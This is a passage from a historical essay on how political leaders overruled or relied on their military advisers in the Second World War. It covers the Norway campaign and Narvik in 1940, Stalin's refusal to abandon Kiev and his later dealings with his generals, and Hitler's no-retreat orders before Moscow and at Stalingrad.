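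Meanwhile the Admiralty was planning Operation Hammer, a direct assault up the Trondheim fjord. On 14 April Forbes replied that it was not feasible unless the government would accept very heavy losses in troops and transports from German bombers. The Admiralty asked him to "consider this important project further". He then said he foresaw no great difficulty for the navy if warships carried the soldiers, though he still regarded the operation as a gamble. Like Carden in 1915, he had ended up answering a question about how to carry out the attack. The planned date slipped from 22 to 26 April, and the assault lost one commander to a stroke and the next to an air crash.

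On 18 April the cruiser *Suffolk* returned home with her stern awash after German aircraft had attacked her for nearly seven hours. The next day the Chiefs, who had been preparing Hammer, advised against it because they did not want to put most of the Home Fleet in a narrow fjord within reach of German aircraft. Churchill could have opposed them, but he supported the change. The new plan was to advance on Trondheim by land from Namsos and from Aandalsnes, a port to the south. Derry points out in *The Advance Towards Trondheim* that without Hammer, German ships had undisputed control of the fjord between the two forces.

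Within days German bombers had wrecked the base at Namsos, and German troops had beaten the leading Allied brigades north and south of Trondheim. On 23 April London sent the next French mountain troops to Narvik. Derry, in *Land Operations*, thinks opinion in London began to turn back to Narvik as the main objective at this point. But the same day Pound revived a version of Hammer. Chamberlain gave preliminary orders for it on the 25th, and the next morning the committee dropped it and decided to evacuate central Norway.

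The navy's staff history, *Battle Summary 17 Part 2*, describes considerable early indecision about where the main effort should go. One of the two generals in central Norway wrote that "plans as such were concocted from hour to hour". The other complained that London assumed any desirable operation could be supplied, and said a proper study would have shown that Aandalsnes could not support three brigades.

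Leaders can overreach in this way without rejecting any particular piece of advice. The Chiefs agreed to nearly every change in Norway and started some of them. Even by Huntington's standards, politicians could fairly judge whether Trondheim mattered more than Narvik to Norway's survival, but they reopened the question too often. A committee can redirect a convoy in an evening, but the men on the quay then need days to find which ship holds the mortar ammunition, and a second change interrupts that work. Huntington's model gives little guidance on how long politicians should leave an aim unchanged once they have set it.

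### Mackesy and Cork at Narvik

Major-General Pierse Mackesy commanded the soldiers sent to Narvik, and Admiral of the Fleet Lord Cork commanded the ships. Mackesy's written orders told him to set up a base and not to land against serious opposition until he had enough troops. Ironside added a handwritten note saying "Boldness is required." Cork had no written orders. According to his despatch in The Gazette, Pound summoned him on 10 April and took him straight to a meeting of ministers and Chiefs of Staff. Churchill later briefed him in a car on the way to the House of Commons. When the two commanders first met, on 15 April, they found they had left Britain with "diametrically opposite views" of what the government wanted, according to Derry's *Narvik*.

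Cork had wanted to attack that morning with 350 Scots Guards and about 200 sailors and marines. An admiral who had been in the battle of the 13th had reported that a small force could take the town. But the Guards had already landed elsewhere, and the Admiralty replied that Cork should attack only together with the general. Churchill quotes the reply in his memoirs, serialised as *A "Ramshackle Campaign"*. London itself therefore discouraged the boldest plan at what was probably the best time to try it.

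Two days later London was pressing both men to assault at once, arguing that *Warspite* would soon have to leave and the French were no longer coming. Mackesy refused. He had no artillery or landing craft and hardly any mortar ammunition. The snow was at least four feet deep, and naval guns could not reach the machine guns behind the crest above the beaches, just as they could not reach defenders behind high ground at the Dardanelles. He warned that a landing from open boats would destroy his brigade. Many senior officers on the spot, including some from the navy, agreed with him.

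In *Campaigns in Norway*, another part of the memoirs, Churchill writes that on 20 April he had Cork put in command of all the forces at Narvik, which placed Mackesy under the more aggressive man. Cork tested the snow himself and sank to his waist. On 24 April his ships bombarded Narvik for three hours in a snowstorm, but the Germans did not surrender and Cork called off the landing. On 3 May Churchill demanded action "even at severe cost", and Cork ordered an assault for the 8th. Derry writes in *The Capture of Narvik* that senior army officers protested, Cork's own chief staff officer sided with them, and Cork sent their objections to London and postponed the attack.

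On 13 May two battalions of the French Foreign Legion landed at Bjerkvik, across the water from Narvik, with tanks and landing craft, supported by a battleship's guns. They lost 36 men. General Claude Auchinleck replaced Mackesy the same day.

Derry leaves open whether Mackesy was right in April. The German mountain troops had lost their artillery overboard on the voyage, and Hitler was inclined to abandon the town. On 23 April their commander received instructions to prepare for evacuation if necessary. Mackesy knew none of this, and he had the better case given what he did know. The success at Bjerkvik partly supports him, because it depended on equipment he did not have in April. Churchill admitted in his memoirs that the difficulties on the spot were far greater than anyone could measure from home. He pressed Mackesy, put him under another officer and pressed again, but he never quite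 overrode him, and no one gave Mackesy a flat order to attack. The diversion of the 146th Brigade did more damage to the Narvik operation than this pressure did, because ministers removed half the force, believing Narvik was easy, and then demanded that the other half attack immediately.

### Other reasons for the defeat

German air power mattered more than any of these decisions. The Germans seized every usable airfield in southern and central Norway at the start, so British aircraft had to fly from carriers or improvised strips. One fighter squadron flew from a frozen lake near Aandalsnes and soon lost all its aircraft. Byford argues in *False Start* (2010) that the Luftwaffe showed for the first time how control of the air, reconnaissance, transport and attack could together decide a joint campaign. The Air Staff had foreseen the danger to any Scandinavian expedition, but ministers and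 planners tended to play it down, perhaps because they had no remedy.

The Germans then achieved surprise, which owed much to British misjudgement. Early on 6 April London received a report from a neutral diplomat in Copenhagen that a German division in ten ships would land at Narvik on the 8th. The Admiralty passed it to Forbes, commenting that it was of doubtful value and might be part of the war of nerves. British planners had assumed that they would move first and had given little serious thought to what they would do if the Germans did.

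The command system made sudden changes easy because the Norway campaign had no supreme commander. The army, navy and air force each took orders from their own ministry. Lieutenant-General Hugh Massy commanded the troops in central Norway from the War Office, as Churchill notes in *Trondheim-or Narvik*. The Chiefs of Staff ran the operations and also attended the committee, so a minister who wanted a brigade moved could raise it with them there. Derry thinks that a separate headquarters, responsible for the result, would have resisted changes of objective much more strongly.

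John Kiszely, a retired British lieutenant general, examined this machinery in *Anatomy of a Campaign* (2017). According to StrategyPage's *Book Review*, he judged the policy, strategy, logistics and planning inadequate, and thought the worst problem was that most senior ministers knew little about war. Churchill was the exception, and his knowledge was useful, but it also meant that few colleagues could question him properly, much as few had questioned Kitchener in 1915.

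Better decisions might have won Trondheim for a time or taken Narvik weeks earlier. They would probably not have saved Norway, because Britain lacked the aircraft and anti-aircraft guns to hold what it took. Derry concludes that, given the resources of 1940, a more or less calamitous outcome was inevitable. The Allies and Norwegians lost about 3,700 men on land, and the Germans lost about 5,300, including those lost on the voyage. The German navy fared worse than the British. At the end of June it had only three cruisers and four destroyers fit for service, too few to be of much use in an invasion of Britain.

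### The Norway Debate

The House of Commons debated the campaign from 7 May, a few days after the evacuation of central Norway. Clement Attlee, the Labour leader, accused the government of lacking "a settled plan for the vital objective". Chamberlain warned against scattering British forces to suit the enemy. This was sensible advice three days before Germany attacked in the west, but it did little to answer Attlee. Churchill closed the debate for the government on 8 May and took full responsibility for what the Admiralty had done. The government won the vote by 281 to 200, but its majority of 81 was well below its usual margin of more than 200, and dozens of its own supporters voted against it or abstained.

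The Strategist's *From the bookshelf* (2018) calls Churchill the fiasco's "architect" and his promotion ironic. "Architect" is too strong for a man who shared nearly every decision with Pound, the Chiefs and Chamberlain, though no other minister had as much influence on the campaign. But MPs also blamed Chamberlain for years of slow rearmament, which Churchill had campaigned against from outside the government, and many thought the conduct of the war too hesitant, a fault few found in Churchill. Labour refused to serve under Chamberlain, who resigned on 10 May, as German armies entered the Low Countries. Churchill became prime minister and also made himself Minister of Defence.

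## 1941–1945: Stalin at Kiev and his later reliance on his generals

By August 1941 Joseph Stalin held even more offices than Churchill. He was head of the Soviet government, commissar for defence and supreme commander, and no parliament or cabinet could remove him. He ran the war through the Stavka, the Soviet high command, and the General Staff that served it. That summer he and Hitler each overruled their senior officers about Ukraine. Their decisions led to a battle east of Kiev in which Stalin lost four armies and Hitler won his largest victory.

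### Hitler turns south

Germany had invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June. By August Army Group Centre, under Field Marshal Fedor von Bock, was about two-thirds of the way to Moscow and far ahead of the army groups on either side. Franz Halder, chief of the army's general staff, wanted it to continue towards Moscow. The Red Army was massing its reserves in front of the capital, and he thought the Germans could destroy them there. Bock agreed, as did General Heinz Guderian, who commanded Panzer Group 2, one of Bock's two armoured forces.

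Hitler called Moscow "only a geographical term". He wanted Ukraine's grain and industry, the route to the Soviet oilfields and, in the north, Leningrad. He also wanted to deal with the Soviet forces on Bock's long southern flank. The dispute paralysed the high command from the third week of July until 23 August (Stahel, *Kiev 1941*, 2012). Hitler visited the army groups and wavered. On 18 August the army sent him a memorandum arguing that an attack on Moscow would need all of September and October, and that no armour could be spared for anything else. Planners on Hitler's own staff endorsed it, but he rejected it and ordered part of Army Group Centre south.

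According to Chrisman at Warfare History Network, Halder suggested to Walther von Brauchitsch, the army's commander-in-chief, that they both resign, but Brauchitsch wavered and neither did. Guderian then flew to Hitler to argue against the move. He came back having accepted an operation he had called impossible only hours earlier, and those at Bock's headquarters never forgave him.

The generals argued after the war that this decision cost Germany Moscow. Stahel doubts they could have taken the city in any case. One of Guderian's armoured divisions had started the invasion with 169 tanks and had 44 working on 20 August. Bock's infantry was struggling to hold off Soviet attacks, and his supply columns needed weeks to build up stocks for another long advance. Hitler's plan at least aimed at a weak part of the Soviet line and a nearer objective.

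It is harder to credit Hitler with foreseeing the result. His reasons were mainly economic, and the size of the victory depended on Stalin keeping his troops where they were. Hitler nevertheless took the victory as proof that he understood war better than his professional advisers. General Alfred Jodl, his chief of operations, had told a colleague in August that nobody should press Hitler to act against his inner convictions, because "his intuition has generally been right."

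### Stalin refuses to leave Kiev

Colonel-General Mikhail Kirponos's South-Western Front (a Soviet "front" was an army group) held a deep bulge reaching west to Kiev, the Ukrainian capital. On 29 July General Georgy Zhukov, chief of the General Staff, told Stalin that the Germans were too worn down to attack Moscow soon. He thought they might instead break through the weak armies north of Kirponos and come in behind him. Zhukov wanted to reinforce those armies, pull Kirponos back across the river Dnepr and give up Kiev. Stalin swore at him and called this rubbish. Zhukov offered to resign, and Stalin sent him to command a front and replaced him with the more pliable Marshal Boris Shaposhnikov.

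That account comes from Zhukov, who had good reason to remember it in his own favour. But Stahel also quotes a message of 18 August in which Zhukov predicted that the Germans would drive through Konotop into Kirponos's rear. Stalin replied that he knew of the danger and had created a new Briansk Front under General Andrei Eremenko to meet it.

Stalin's mistake was understandable at first. He had credible intelligence that Guderian's moves south were only a preliminary to an attack on Moscow, so he told Eremenko that his main task was to protect the capital. Halder, Bock and Guderian had wanted the attack Stalin expected, but he had not allowed for Hitler overruling them.

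By September Stalin no longer had this excuse. Eremenko had sent more than 250,000 men against Guderian's flank and lost about 100,000 of them. Stalin had urged him to report victories and sent him reserves from other sectors, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. The attacks slowed Guderian, but Stalin did not use the time to withdraw Kirponos's troops.

On 10 September German tanks took Romny, far behind Kirponos's forces, and Kirponos asked that day for a general withdrawal. Shaposhnikov, whom Stalin had rebuked for recommending one on 7 September, now called the German thrust a mere "sortie". Stalin telephoned Kirponos and told him to "stop looking for lines of retreat and start looking for lines of resistance". The next day Marshal Semyon Budyonny, who commanded the whole southern sector, warned that delay would cost large numbers of men and guns, and Stalin dismissed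 him. Two nights later Kirponos's chief of staff, Major-General Vasily Tupikov, telegraphed that catastrophe was a couple of days away. Stalin called the report panicky.

Stalin was probably less confident than he sounded. On 13 September he asked Churchill to send 25 to 30 British divisions to fight on Soviet soil, an extraordinary request from such a secretive ruler.

On 15 September Guderian's tanks made firm contact with a second armoured force coming from the south. Marshal Semyon Timoshenko, Budyonny's replacement, gave oral permission to retreat on the 16th, but Kirponos, who had Stalin's direct orders to stay, wanted it in writing. The answer from Moscow, sent at 11.40 the following night, authorised him to leave Kiev but did not mention retreating to the new line about 200 kilometres to the east. Kirponos had ordered a breakout on his own authority a few hours earlier. He died in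 it on 20 September, the day after the city fell, and the last large pocket held out until the 26th.

Stahel thinks the Soviets had almost no chance of keeping Kiev by late August. Stalin's override therefore caused the loss of the army group defending the city, but not of the city itself. Kirponos would probably have saved much of his force if he had left in the first week of September, despite bad roads, German aircraft and heavy losses. An earlier retreat supports this, because in August the Stavka had let the neighbouring Southern Front withdraw a long way to the lower Dnepr, and its armies had escaped.

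Shaposhnikov, the chief of the General Staff, shares the blame, as Stahel argues. He hid his opinion, so Kirponos could not know that Shaposhnikov had recommended the same retreat three days earlier. Stalin had made honest advice so dangerous that his staff presented his view to the front as their own assessment.

### How many men Stalin lost

The German command claimed 665,000 prisoners, 884 tanks and 3,718 guns. Soviet records list 616,000 men killed, captured or missing, fewer than the Germans claimed as prisoners alone.

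German units mostly estimated how many prisoners they took, and Stahel suggests that they counted some columns twice or added men taken in earlier battles. Propaganda may also have inflated the count. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, announced 574,000 prisoners on 27 September, and a day later the total was 91,000 higher. British radio accused the Germans of including local civilians.

The Soviet figure has problems too. Official Russian tables date the operation from 7 July, so they include men lost weeks before the encirclement, and staff fleeing through marshes could not keep accurate records. Stahel treats the German figure as a high estimate at best. The number of prisoners seems more likely to have been nearer half a million. Most of them probably died within months, since about 2 million of the 3.3 million Soviet soldiers the Germans captured in 1941 were dead by February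 1942.

### The failures of early 1942

Stalin did not change his methods after Kiev. The Red Army drove the Germans back from Moscow in December, and in January Stalin widened the counterattack into an offensive along most of the front. Zhukov writes in his memoirs that he argued for concentrating on the sector west of Moscow, and that Shaposhnikov told him afterwards that arguing had been useless because Stalin had already decided. Zhukov eventually called the battle "a Pyrrhic victory". HistoryNet's review of Stahel's later book *Retreat from Moscow* puts Soviet losses in this period at about 500,000 men a month, at least six times the German rate.

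The Stavka sometimes gave reasons for refusing a retreat. When the 2nd Shock Army was stuck in the swamps along the Volkhov River that spring, the Stavka objected that a proposed new line would take at least four divisions to hold and would not protect the army's supply route. Stalin ordered an attack instead, according to the podcast The Eastern Front. The objections were sensible, but the Germans had destroyed the army by the end of June.

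The defeat at Kharkov in May was more complicated because Stalin's military advisers disagreed. Timoshenko proposed the offensive, Shaposhnikov doubted it, and Stalin approved a reduced version. It began on 12 May. Five days later German armour hit its southern flank, and General Alexander Vasilevsky, standing in as chief of the General Staff, asked Stalin to halt it. Stalin consulted Timoshenko, who wanted to continue, and let him. The order to stop came on 19 May, which was too late, and the Red Army lost more than 270,000 men.

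Stalin overruled his staff here by listening to his field commander. Advice to "trust the generals" would not have helped him choose between them, which is one of Cohen's reasons for thinking that a leader has to question generals closely. Stalin could have asked Timoshenko what forces he had left to meet an attack from the south.

Even this account depends on men with reputations to protect. Nikita Khrushchev, Timoshenko's political colleague at Kharkov and later the Soviet leader, claimed in 1956 that he had begged Stalin to stop and that Stalin would not come to the telephone. Zhukov replied in his memoirs that he had heard Stalin's conversations with the front and that its leaders had given no such warning.

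### From Stalingrad to Kursk

The changes people cite as proof that Stalin learned to rely on his generals began in June 1942, when Vasilevsky formally became chief of the General Staff. In late August, with the Germans at Stalingrad, Stalin made Zhukov his deputy supreme commander. According to Weapons and Warfare, Stalin had learned during the war that Zhukov would not panic, although Zhukov had also contradicted him more often than most.

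On 9 October Stalin ended the commissars' share in command. Commissars were Communist Party officials attached to military units, and since July 1941 commanders had needed their agreement to issue orders. The commissars now became the commanders' deputies for political work. Senior party officials still sat on the councils that ran fronts and armies, so the reform did more to free colonels than front commanders.

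In Zhukov's famous account, the idea for the Stalingrad counteroffensive began on 12 September, when he and Vasilevsky were murmuring in a corner of Stalin's office about finding "another solution". Stalin overheard, asked what they meant, and gave them a day to work it out. They returned with a plan to strike the weak Romanian armies on either side of the city and surround the Germans inside it.

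The meeting may not have happened. Geoffrey Roberts, Zhukov's biographer, and the American military historian David Glantz have both pointed out that Stalin's office appointment book shows no visit from Zhukov between 31 August and 26 September. Stalin also saw people outside his office, so the gap is not conclusive. But Glantz's work with Jonathan House gives more weight to proposals from other officers, including one that Eremenko made in early October. Several people probably developed the plan over a period of weeks.

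Stalin's conduct just before the attack is better documented. On 12 November he telegraphed Zhukov that if the air force was not ready it would be better to wait, and the attack began on the 19th. Vasilevsky recalled that in the last days before it General Vasily Volsky, who was to lead an armoured corps in the southern attack, wrote to Stalin predicting disaster. Stalin telephoned him, spoke calmly and left him in command, though a year earlier he had dismissed Budyonny for a better-founded warning.

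Success soon made Stalin overconfident again. In February 1943 Soviet armies pushed on past Kharkov although their supplies were failing, and a German counterattack threw them back. That defeat probably made him more willing to wait that summer at Kursk, where a bulge in the Soviet line was a likely target for a German attack. On 8 April Zhukov advised him in writing to let the Germans attack first and wear out their tanks on prepared defences, then to strike with fresh reserves. The General Staff asked the front commanders for their views. On 12 April Stalin met Zhukov, Vasilevsky and the staff's operations chief, Alexei Antonov, and provisionally accepted the plan.

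Stalin found it hard to wait. General Nikolai Vatutin, who commanded the southern side of the bulge, later pressed to attack first, and Stalin was tempted. Zhukov, Vasilevsky and Antonov talked him out of it more than once. The Germans attacked on 5 July, and within a week the Red Army was counterattacking.

### How the Stavka settled an argument

By then the General Staff had a regular routine. General Sergei Shtemenko, who ran its operations section from 1943, described two telephone reports a day to Stalin and a third in person late at night, with maps for every front. Officers drafted orders on the spot, and Stalin signed or changed them. For a large operation, front commanders sent proposals, the staff checked them against available troops and supplies, and the commanders often came to Moscow to defend them. Zhukov or Vasilevsky then went out to supervise the attack and reported back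 every day.

This gave Stalin several accounts of the same situation, which made it harder for one frightened official to do what Shaposhnikov had done in September 1941. It also let him control operations in detail, since he could ask about a single corps at midnight and expect an answer. He stayed more involved in operations than Huntington would have wanted, but he began to ask more questions before deciding.

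### Did Stalin learn to listen?

Most of the evidence that Stalin came to rely on his generals comes from the generals themselves. Zhukov published his memoirs in 1969 and Vasilevsky published his in the 1970s, both under censorship. Glantz (2001), in *The Soviet-German War 1941-1945*, writes that Soviet officials vetted even the most scholarly histories, and that about 40 per cent of the war's operations were missing from the record. The memoirists had a motive to show Stalin learning to take professional advice, because this countered Khrushchev's portrayal of him as incompetent and made their own part in the victory look larger.

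The story that Stalin did better once he relied on his generals leaves out some battles, including one that weakens it. In November 1942, alongside the Stalingrad attack, the Red Army launched Operation Mars against the German salient at Rzhev, west of Moscow. Zhukov supervised it, and it failed with enormous losses. In his memoirs, he treats it as a diversion to keep German reserves away from Stalingrad. Glantz considers it a major offensive in its own right, and its scale supports that view. Stalin's most trusted adviser could therefore give him very bad advice, and tens of thousands of soldiers died because Stalin followed it.

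The Red Army was also winning for other reasons. Glantz counts 2.7 million Soviet soldiers in the theatre facing 3.8 million Axis troops in June 1941, and 6.7 million facing 3.9 million in July 1943. By then its officers also had two years' experience. A leader with those advantages can make more mistakes and still win, so better results do not prove that Stalin was making better decisions.

Roberts nevertheless argues in *Stalin's Wars* (2006) that Stalin learned from his errors and became an effective supreme commander. Records from the time, which do not depend on anyone's memory, support a modest version of this claim. The telegram of 12 November and the Kursk reports of April 1943 show him asking for advice and accepting delay. But the change came late, and he relapsed in February 1943.

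Stalin also continued to use coercion. In July 1941 he had the commander of the defeated Western Front shot, and Kirponos knew this when he asked for his order in writing. During the battle for Kiev, Stalin ordered every division there to form a "blocking detachment" to keep its own troops in line. In July 1942 his Order No. 227, known by its slogan "Not a step back!", extended the use of these detachments and created penal battalions. The secret police continued to watch senior officers. Konstantin Rokossovsky, who commanded the northern side of the Kursk bulge, had spent more than two years in their prisons before the war.

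When Vasilevsky was late with a daily report in August 1943, Stalin sent him a message, which Vasilevsky later printed in his memoirs, threatening to remove him as chief of the General Staff if he was late again. Officers in the unequal dialogue that Cohen describes risked their jobs, but Stalin's generals could not be sure that they risked only their jobs. They told him more from late 1942 because he punished them for it less often, but he could go back to punishing them whenever he liked. In June 1946 he accused Zhukov of claiming too much credit for the victories and sent him to command the military district at Odessa.

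## 1941–1943: Hitler's no-retreat orders from Moscow to Stalingrad

Hitler was taking authority away from his generals at a time when Stalin was slowly giving his more. German officers had long practised *Auftragstaktik*, which means giving a subordinate an aim and letting him choose how to reach it. A general told to protect a railway could decide which villages to hold and which to give up. Hitler withdrew that freedom in December 1941, when he forbade the armies outside Moscow to retreat. They survived the winter, and he came to believe that his will had saved them. A year later he gave a similar order at Stalingrad and lost the army there.

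### The crisis before Moscow

After Kiev the Germans turned back towards Moscow, and by early December their attack had stalled just short of the city. The generals had wanted this last effort at least as much as Hitler had. According to Megargee's *Rejecting Catastrophe*, Halder proposed in November that the army advance to a line at least 250 kilometres beyond Moscow. His own staff and the army groups' officers objected, and he settled for Moscow itself. When a supply officer warned him that stocks were precarious, Halder clapped him on the back and said that conducting a war took a little luck.

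The Red Army counterattacked on 5 and 6 December with reserves that German intelligence did not know it had. Engines would not start in the cold and guns froze into their emplacements, so the Germans lost equipment every time they moved. One armoured group reported soldiers heading west without weapons, leading a calf on a rope or pulling a sled of potatoes.

Field Marshal Bock, who commanded Army Group Centre, had no confident answer. Ziemke and Bauer (1987), in *Moscow to Stalingrad*, trace his changes of mind through the army group's war diary. On 9 December he warned Halder that he could not withstand a determined attack anywhere on his front. He then told his armies to plan a retreat of 60 to 90 miles, to a line running from Rzhev in the north to Kursk in the south, but he doubted that it would help. Nobody had fortified the line, preparing it would take weeks, and setting out before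 then would be "an excursion into nowhere". Field Marshal Günther von Kluge, who commanded the Fourth Army, pointed out that the Russians could attack the new line within three days.

By 13 December Bock and his army commanders had come to favour retreat. Kluge argued for sacrificing the equipment to save the men. Brauchitsch, the army's commander-in-chief, agreed with them the next day. Hitler at first allowed only short adjustments to the front, but on the 15th he seemed ready to permit the whole withdrawal. On the 16th he changed his mind. That day Bock admitted to Hitler's adjutant that he could not tell whether holding or retreating was more dangerous. At midnight Hitler telephoned Bock and told him to close the holes in his front and "not to go a step back". When Bock objected that the front could rip open at any hour, Hitler replied that he would have to take that chance.

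Hitler overrode his commanders' advice, but they had agreed on it for only three days, and Bock still half doubted it. None of them could name a position where the army would be safe.

### The halt order

The written order reached Army Group Centre on 18 December, and Ziemke and Bauer print it in their chapter *The Counteroffensive*. Hitler forbade "larger evasive movements" because they would lead to the total loss of heavy weapons and equipment. Officers were to go forward in person and compel the troops to "fanatical resistance", even where the enemy had broken through beside or behind them. This resistance was meant to gain time for reinforcements to arrive from Germany and the West. Commanders could consider withdrawing only once reserves had occupied positions farther back.

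An officer could check the reasons for the order: there was no prepared line in the rear, the guns could not be moved, and help was coming, though most of it was weeks away.

On 19 December Hitler accepted Brauchitsch's resignation and took his place as commander-in-chief of the army. Brauchitsch was ill, and Hitler had lately used him, in Halder's words, "as little more than a letter carrier". Halder stayed on and now saw Hitler every day. On 20 December Hitler instructed him on how to fight in the East, down to bakers' duty to defend their own positions and the use of artillery fire to blow rifle pits in the frozen ground.

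Kluge had succeeded Bock at Army Group Centre on 19 December, and he spent the next month telephoning for permission to withdraw. On 23 December, after questioning him in detail about how much equipment would be lost, Hitler allowed him to pull back part of the Fourth Army if there was no other way. On the 29th he let it leave the town of Kaluga, which it had almost lost already. When Kluge asked for more the next day, Hitler recalled the ten-day barrages of the First World War, in which troops had held their positions with a tenth of their men left. Kluge replied that it had not been 26 degrees below zero in France. On New Year's Eve Kluge told Hitler that one corps of the Ninth Army had begun to fall back. Hitler stopped the withdrawal and ruled that nobody could begin another without the supreme command's approval.

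Some of Hitler's questions were good. He asked Kluge how long the general could hold the new line, and Kluge could not say. Some senior officers also supported Hitler. Halder kept predicting that the crisis would pass in two weeks and that the army group would regret any ground it gave up. General Georg-Hans Reinhardt, whose armoured troops held a solid position on the Lama River, opposed retreating because his equipment was frozen in and his men could have taken only their rifles.

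### Two generals who disobeyed

Guderian, who commanded the Second Panzer Army south of Moscow, told the army group's chief of staff that he would file the halt order and not pass it on, even under threat of court martial. On 20 December he flew to Hitler to argue for a retreat, and Hitler ordered him to hold his front where it stood. Over the next five days his troops retreated almost to the Oka and Zusha rivers, where he had wanted to go all along. Kluge learned how far only when he read the situation reports late on Christmas night. Guderian told him he was leading his army in a way he could justify to his conscience. Kluge complained to Halder that he was "basically entirely on Guderian's side" but that Guderian had to obey and keep him informed. Hitler removed Guderian the next morning, as Ziemke and Bauer recount in a second chapter, also called *The Counteroffensive*.

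Two weeks later Hitler also dismissed General Erich Hoepner of the Fourth Panzer Army. By the morning of 8 January Soviet troops had cut the only cleared road behind one of Hoepner's corps. Kluge told him at noon to alert the corps for a withdrawal, because Hitler's permission could come at any minute. Hoepner waited for an hour and three-quarters, failed to reach Halder by telephone, and ordered the withdrawal himself. Kluge quickly pointed out that he had used the word "prepare". The dismissal came that night. Four days later Hitler allowed the Fourth Panzer Army to withdraw about ten miles, which completed the movement Hoepner had begun. By then its troops had spent four more days fighting in the open snow, and the Russians knew that a withdrawal was coming.

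By mid-January Soviet forces had broken through on both sides of the army group and were closing in on Vyazma, the railway junction that supplied most of it. On the 15th Hitler agreed in principle to a general retreat to roughly the line Bock had proposed a month earlier. In the confirming order, which Ziemke and Bauer quote in *Hitler And Stalin*, he noted that it was the first major withdrawal he had ordered in the war.

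### Did the order save the army?

Günther Blumentritt, the Fourth Army's chief of staff that December, wrote after the war that Hitler had averted the catastrophe. He called the order "fanatical" but "undoubtedly correct". His judgement carries some weight because German generals writing in the 1950s seldom gave Hitler credit. Megargee also thinks the Germans arguably held on largely because of Hitler's determination.

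Stahel (2024) disagrees in *Hitler's 'Halt Order'*, arguing that Hitler imposed a single policy on a front where conditions varied enormously, with long quiet stretches between the points of crisis. Hitler could review only the most prominent emergencies, and he usually gave way after days of argument that led to more deaths and made the eventual withdrawal harder. In Stahel's view, the army group survived because officers at every level reinterpreted or evaded the order, continuing to practice Auftragstaktik despite Hitler's attempt to abolish it.

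In Stahel's best-known example, Kluge passed on the order by telling Guderian to give up no ground unnecessarily, but not to hold it if that meant the destruction of his troops. The written order was not so lenient. But Stahel takes the remark from a biography of Guderian, and Kluge sounds much stricter in the telephone calls that his headquarters recorded that week. He repeatedly warned Guderian not to withdraw without Hitler's approval, and his report ended Guderian's command. Kluge could enforce an order more strictly than he described it to a subordinate, so his softer words alone do not show that the army group ignored the order.

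The two men are also answering slightly different questions. Blumentritt was thinking of a single great retreat across the snow, like the one that destroyed Napoleon's army in 1812, whereas Stahel is mostly concerned with many short withdrawals. Hitler's order could have prevented a great retreat even if commanders needed to break it in dozens of places.

To separate the readings, a historian would compare the men and guns lost by units that fell back with the losses of units that stood under similar pressure. Some of this evidence exists. Reinhardt's and Hoepner's armoured groups retreated quickly, broke contact with the Russians and stopped at the Lama and Ruza rivers by 19 December. After a night or two of sleep and some hot food, the men's morale recovered, and they halted five Soviet armies. So a retreat did not have to become a rout, but Reinhardt's group alone had abandoned or destroyed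 289 tanks by the time it reached the Lama. Both generals had also doubted that they could stop on the rivers, which suggests that commanders were underestimating what their troops could still do when ordered to stand.

Evading a no-retreat order could help one army but endanger the next. Guderian's withdrawal seemed to succeed for his own army, whose east-facing front was stable by the first week of January, although Soviet pressure there was weaker than farther north. But a gap had opened between his army and the Fourth Army, and it widened as the two fell back in different directions. By January it was 50 miles across, and Soviet troops were pouring through it towards the Fourth Army's supply road. Kluge accused Guderian of failing to get men to the Oka in time to block them. Counting casualties only in the army that disobeyed would miss this danger.

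It would also help to know how far units actually moved and when, and whether they had permission. The war diaries record this, but not always accurately, because officers in 1941 had reason to hide withdrawals that they would have reason to boast of after the war. Kluge, for example, found that Guderian had let one division retreat farther than he had reported.

The Soviet forces were also weak enough that they might have failed to destroy Army Group Centre whether it stood or retreated. On 9 December the command of the Soviet West Front complained that its troops were pushing the Germans back head-on instead of going round them. Many of the troops were half-trained. In January Stalin spread the offensive along most of the front, which Megargee thinks helped the Germans considerably.

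The no-retreat order probably did some good in its first days, when the Germans had no defensive line behind the front and frightened soldiers were fleeing west. The case for it is weaker after Christmas. By January, commanders were asking for limited withdrawals, several of which Hitler later allowed in worse conditions. Stahel argues persuasively that the exceptions to the order were necessary, but less persuasively that the order contributed nothing.

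Hitler's orders also gave his commanders reasons to tell him less about the front while he was trying to control it in more detail than before. Under Auftragstaktik, a general who moved a division back could report it openly because the decision was his to make. Once Hitler had forbidden such decisions, a general who withdrew had to conceal it or claim the enemy had forced it on him.

### The divided offensive of 1942

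In the summer of 1942 Hitler attacked in the south, towards the oil of the Caucasus and the city of Stalingrad on the Volga. He moved to a headquarters near Vinnitsa in Ukraine and directed operations himself, according to *Invasion!*, the opening chapter of the US Army's history of the later war in the East.

*Stalingrad to Berlin* (Ziemke, 1968) describes Hitler as tinkering to find the smallest force that would take Stalingrad. In mid-July he sent the Fourth Panzer Army south towards Rostov and left the Sixth Army, under General Friedrich Paulus, to advance on Stalingrad alone. On 23 July he sent Army Group A on into the Caucasus and gave Paulus a definite order to take the city. At the end of the month he turned the Fourth Panzer Army round again to attack Stalingrad from the south, with an armoured corps that had already covered 400 miles. The Caucasus had priority for supplies, so the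 quartermaster gave Army Group A half the trucks of Army Group B, which included the Sixth Army. By the end of the campaign the two army groups stood almost back to back, nearly 400 miles apart.

The Sixth Army reached the Volga in August. By late September it held half of Stalingrad, had closed the river to shipping and could shell the rest of the city. Ziemke thinks it would have been prudent to stop there. But on 28 September Hitler promised a Berlin audience that the Germans would take Stalingrad and that nobody would drive them out. The fighting went on from building to building until some of Paulus's infantry battalions had fewer than 80 men.

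To concentrate in the city, the Germans left long stretches of the front on either side to Romanian, Italian and Hungarian armies with few weapons that could stop a tank. Hitler saw the danger earlier than his intelligence staff. From mid-August he worried about a Soviet thrust across the Don towards Rostov. The army's Eastern Intelligence Branch expected the main blow to fall on Army Group Centre, and it was partly right, since the Soviets also attacked there in Operation Mars. On 4 November Hitler ordered three divisions moved from the English Channel to positions behind the Italians and Romanians, but they could not arrive before December. On 17 November he was still demanding one more all-out attack inside Stalingrad.

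Two days later Soviet tanks broke through the Romanians north-west of the city, and on the 20th others broke through to the south. The two forces met behind the Sixth Army on 23 November, trapping about a quarter of a million men.

### What the commanders advised

On 21 November, before the ring had closed, Hitler ordered Paulus to stand fast despite the danger of a "temporary encirclement" and told him orders about supply by air would follow. The day before, Hans Jeschonnek, the air force's chief of staff, had assured Hitler that an airlift was feasible, because the air force had kept 100,000 encircled men alive at Demyansk, south of Leningrad, the previous winter.

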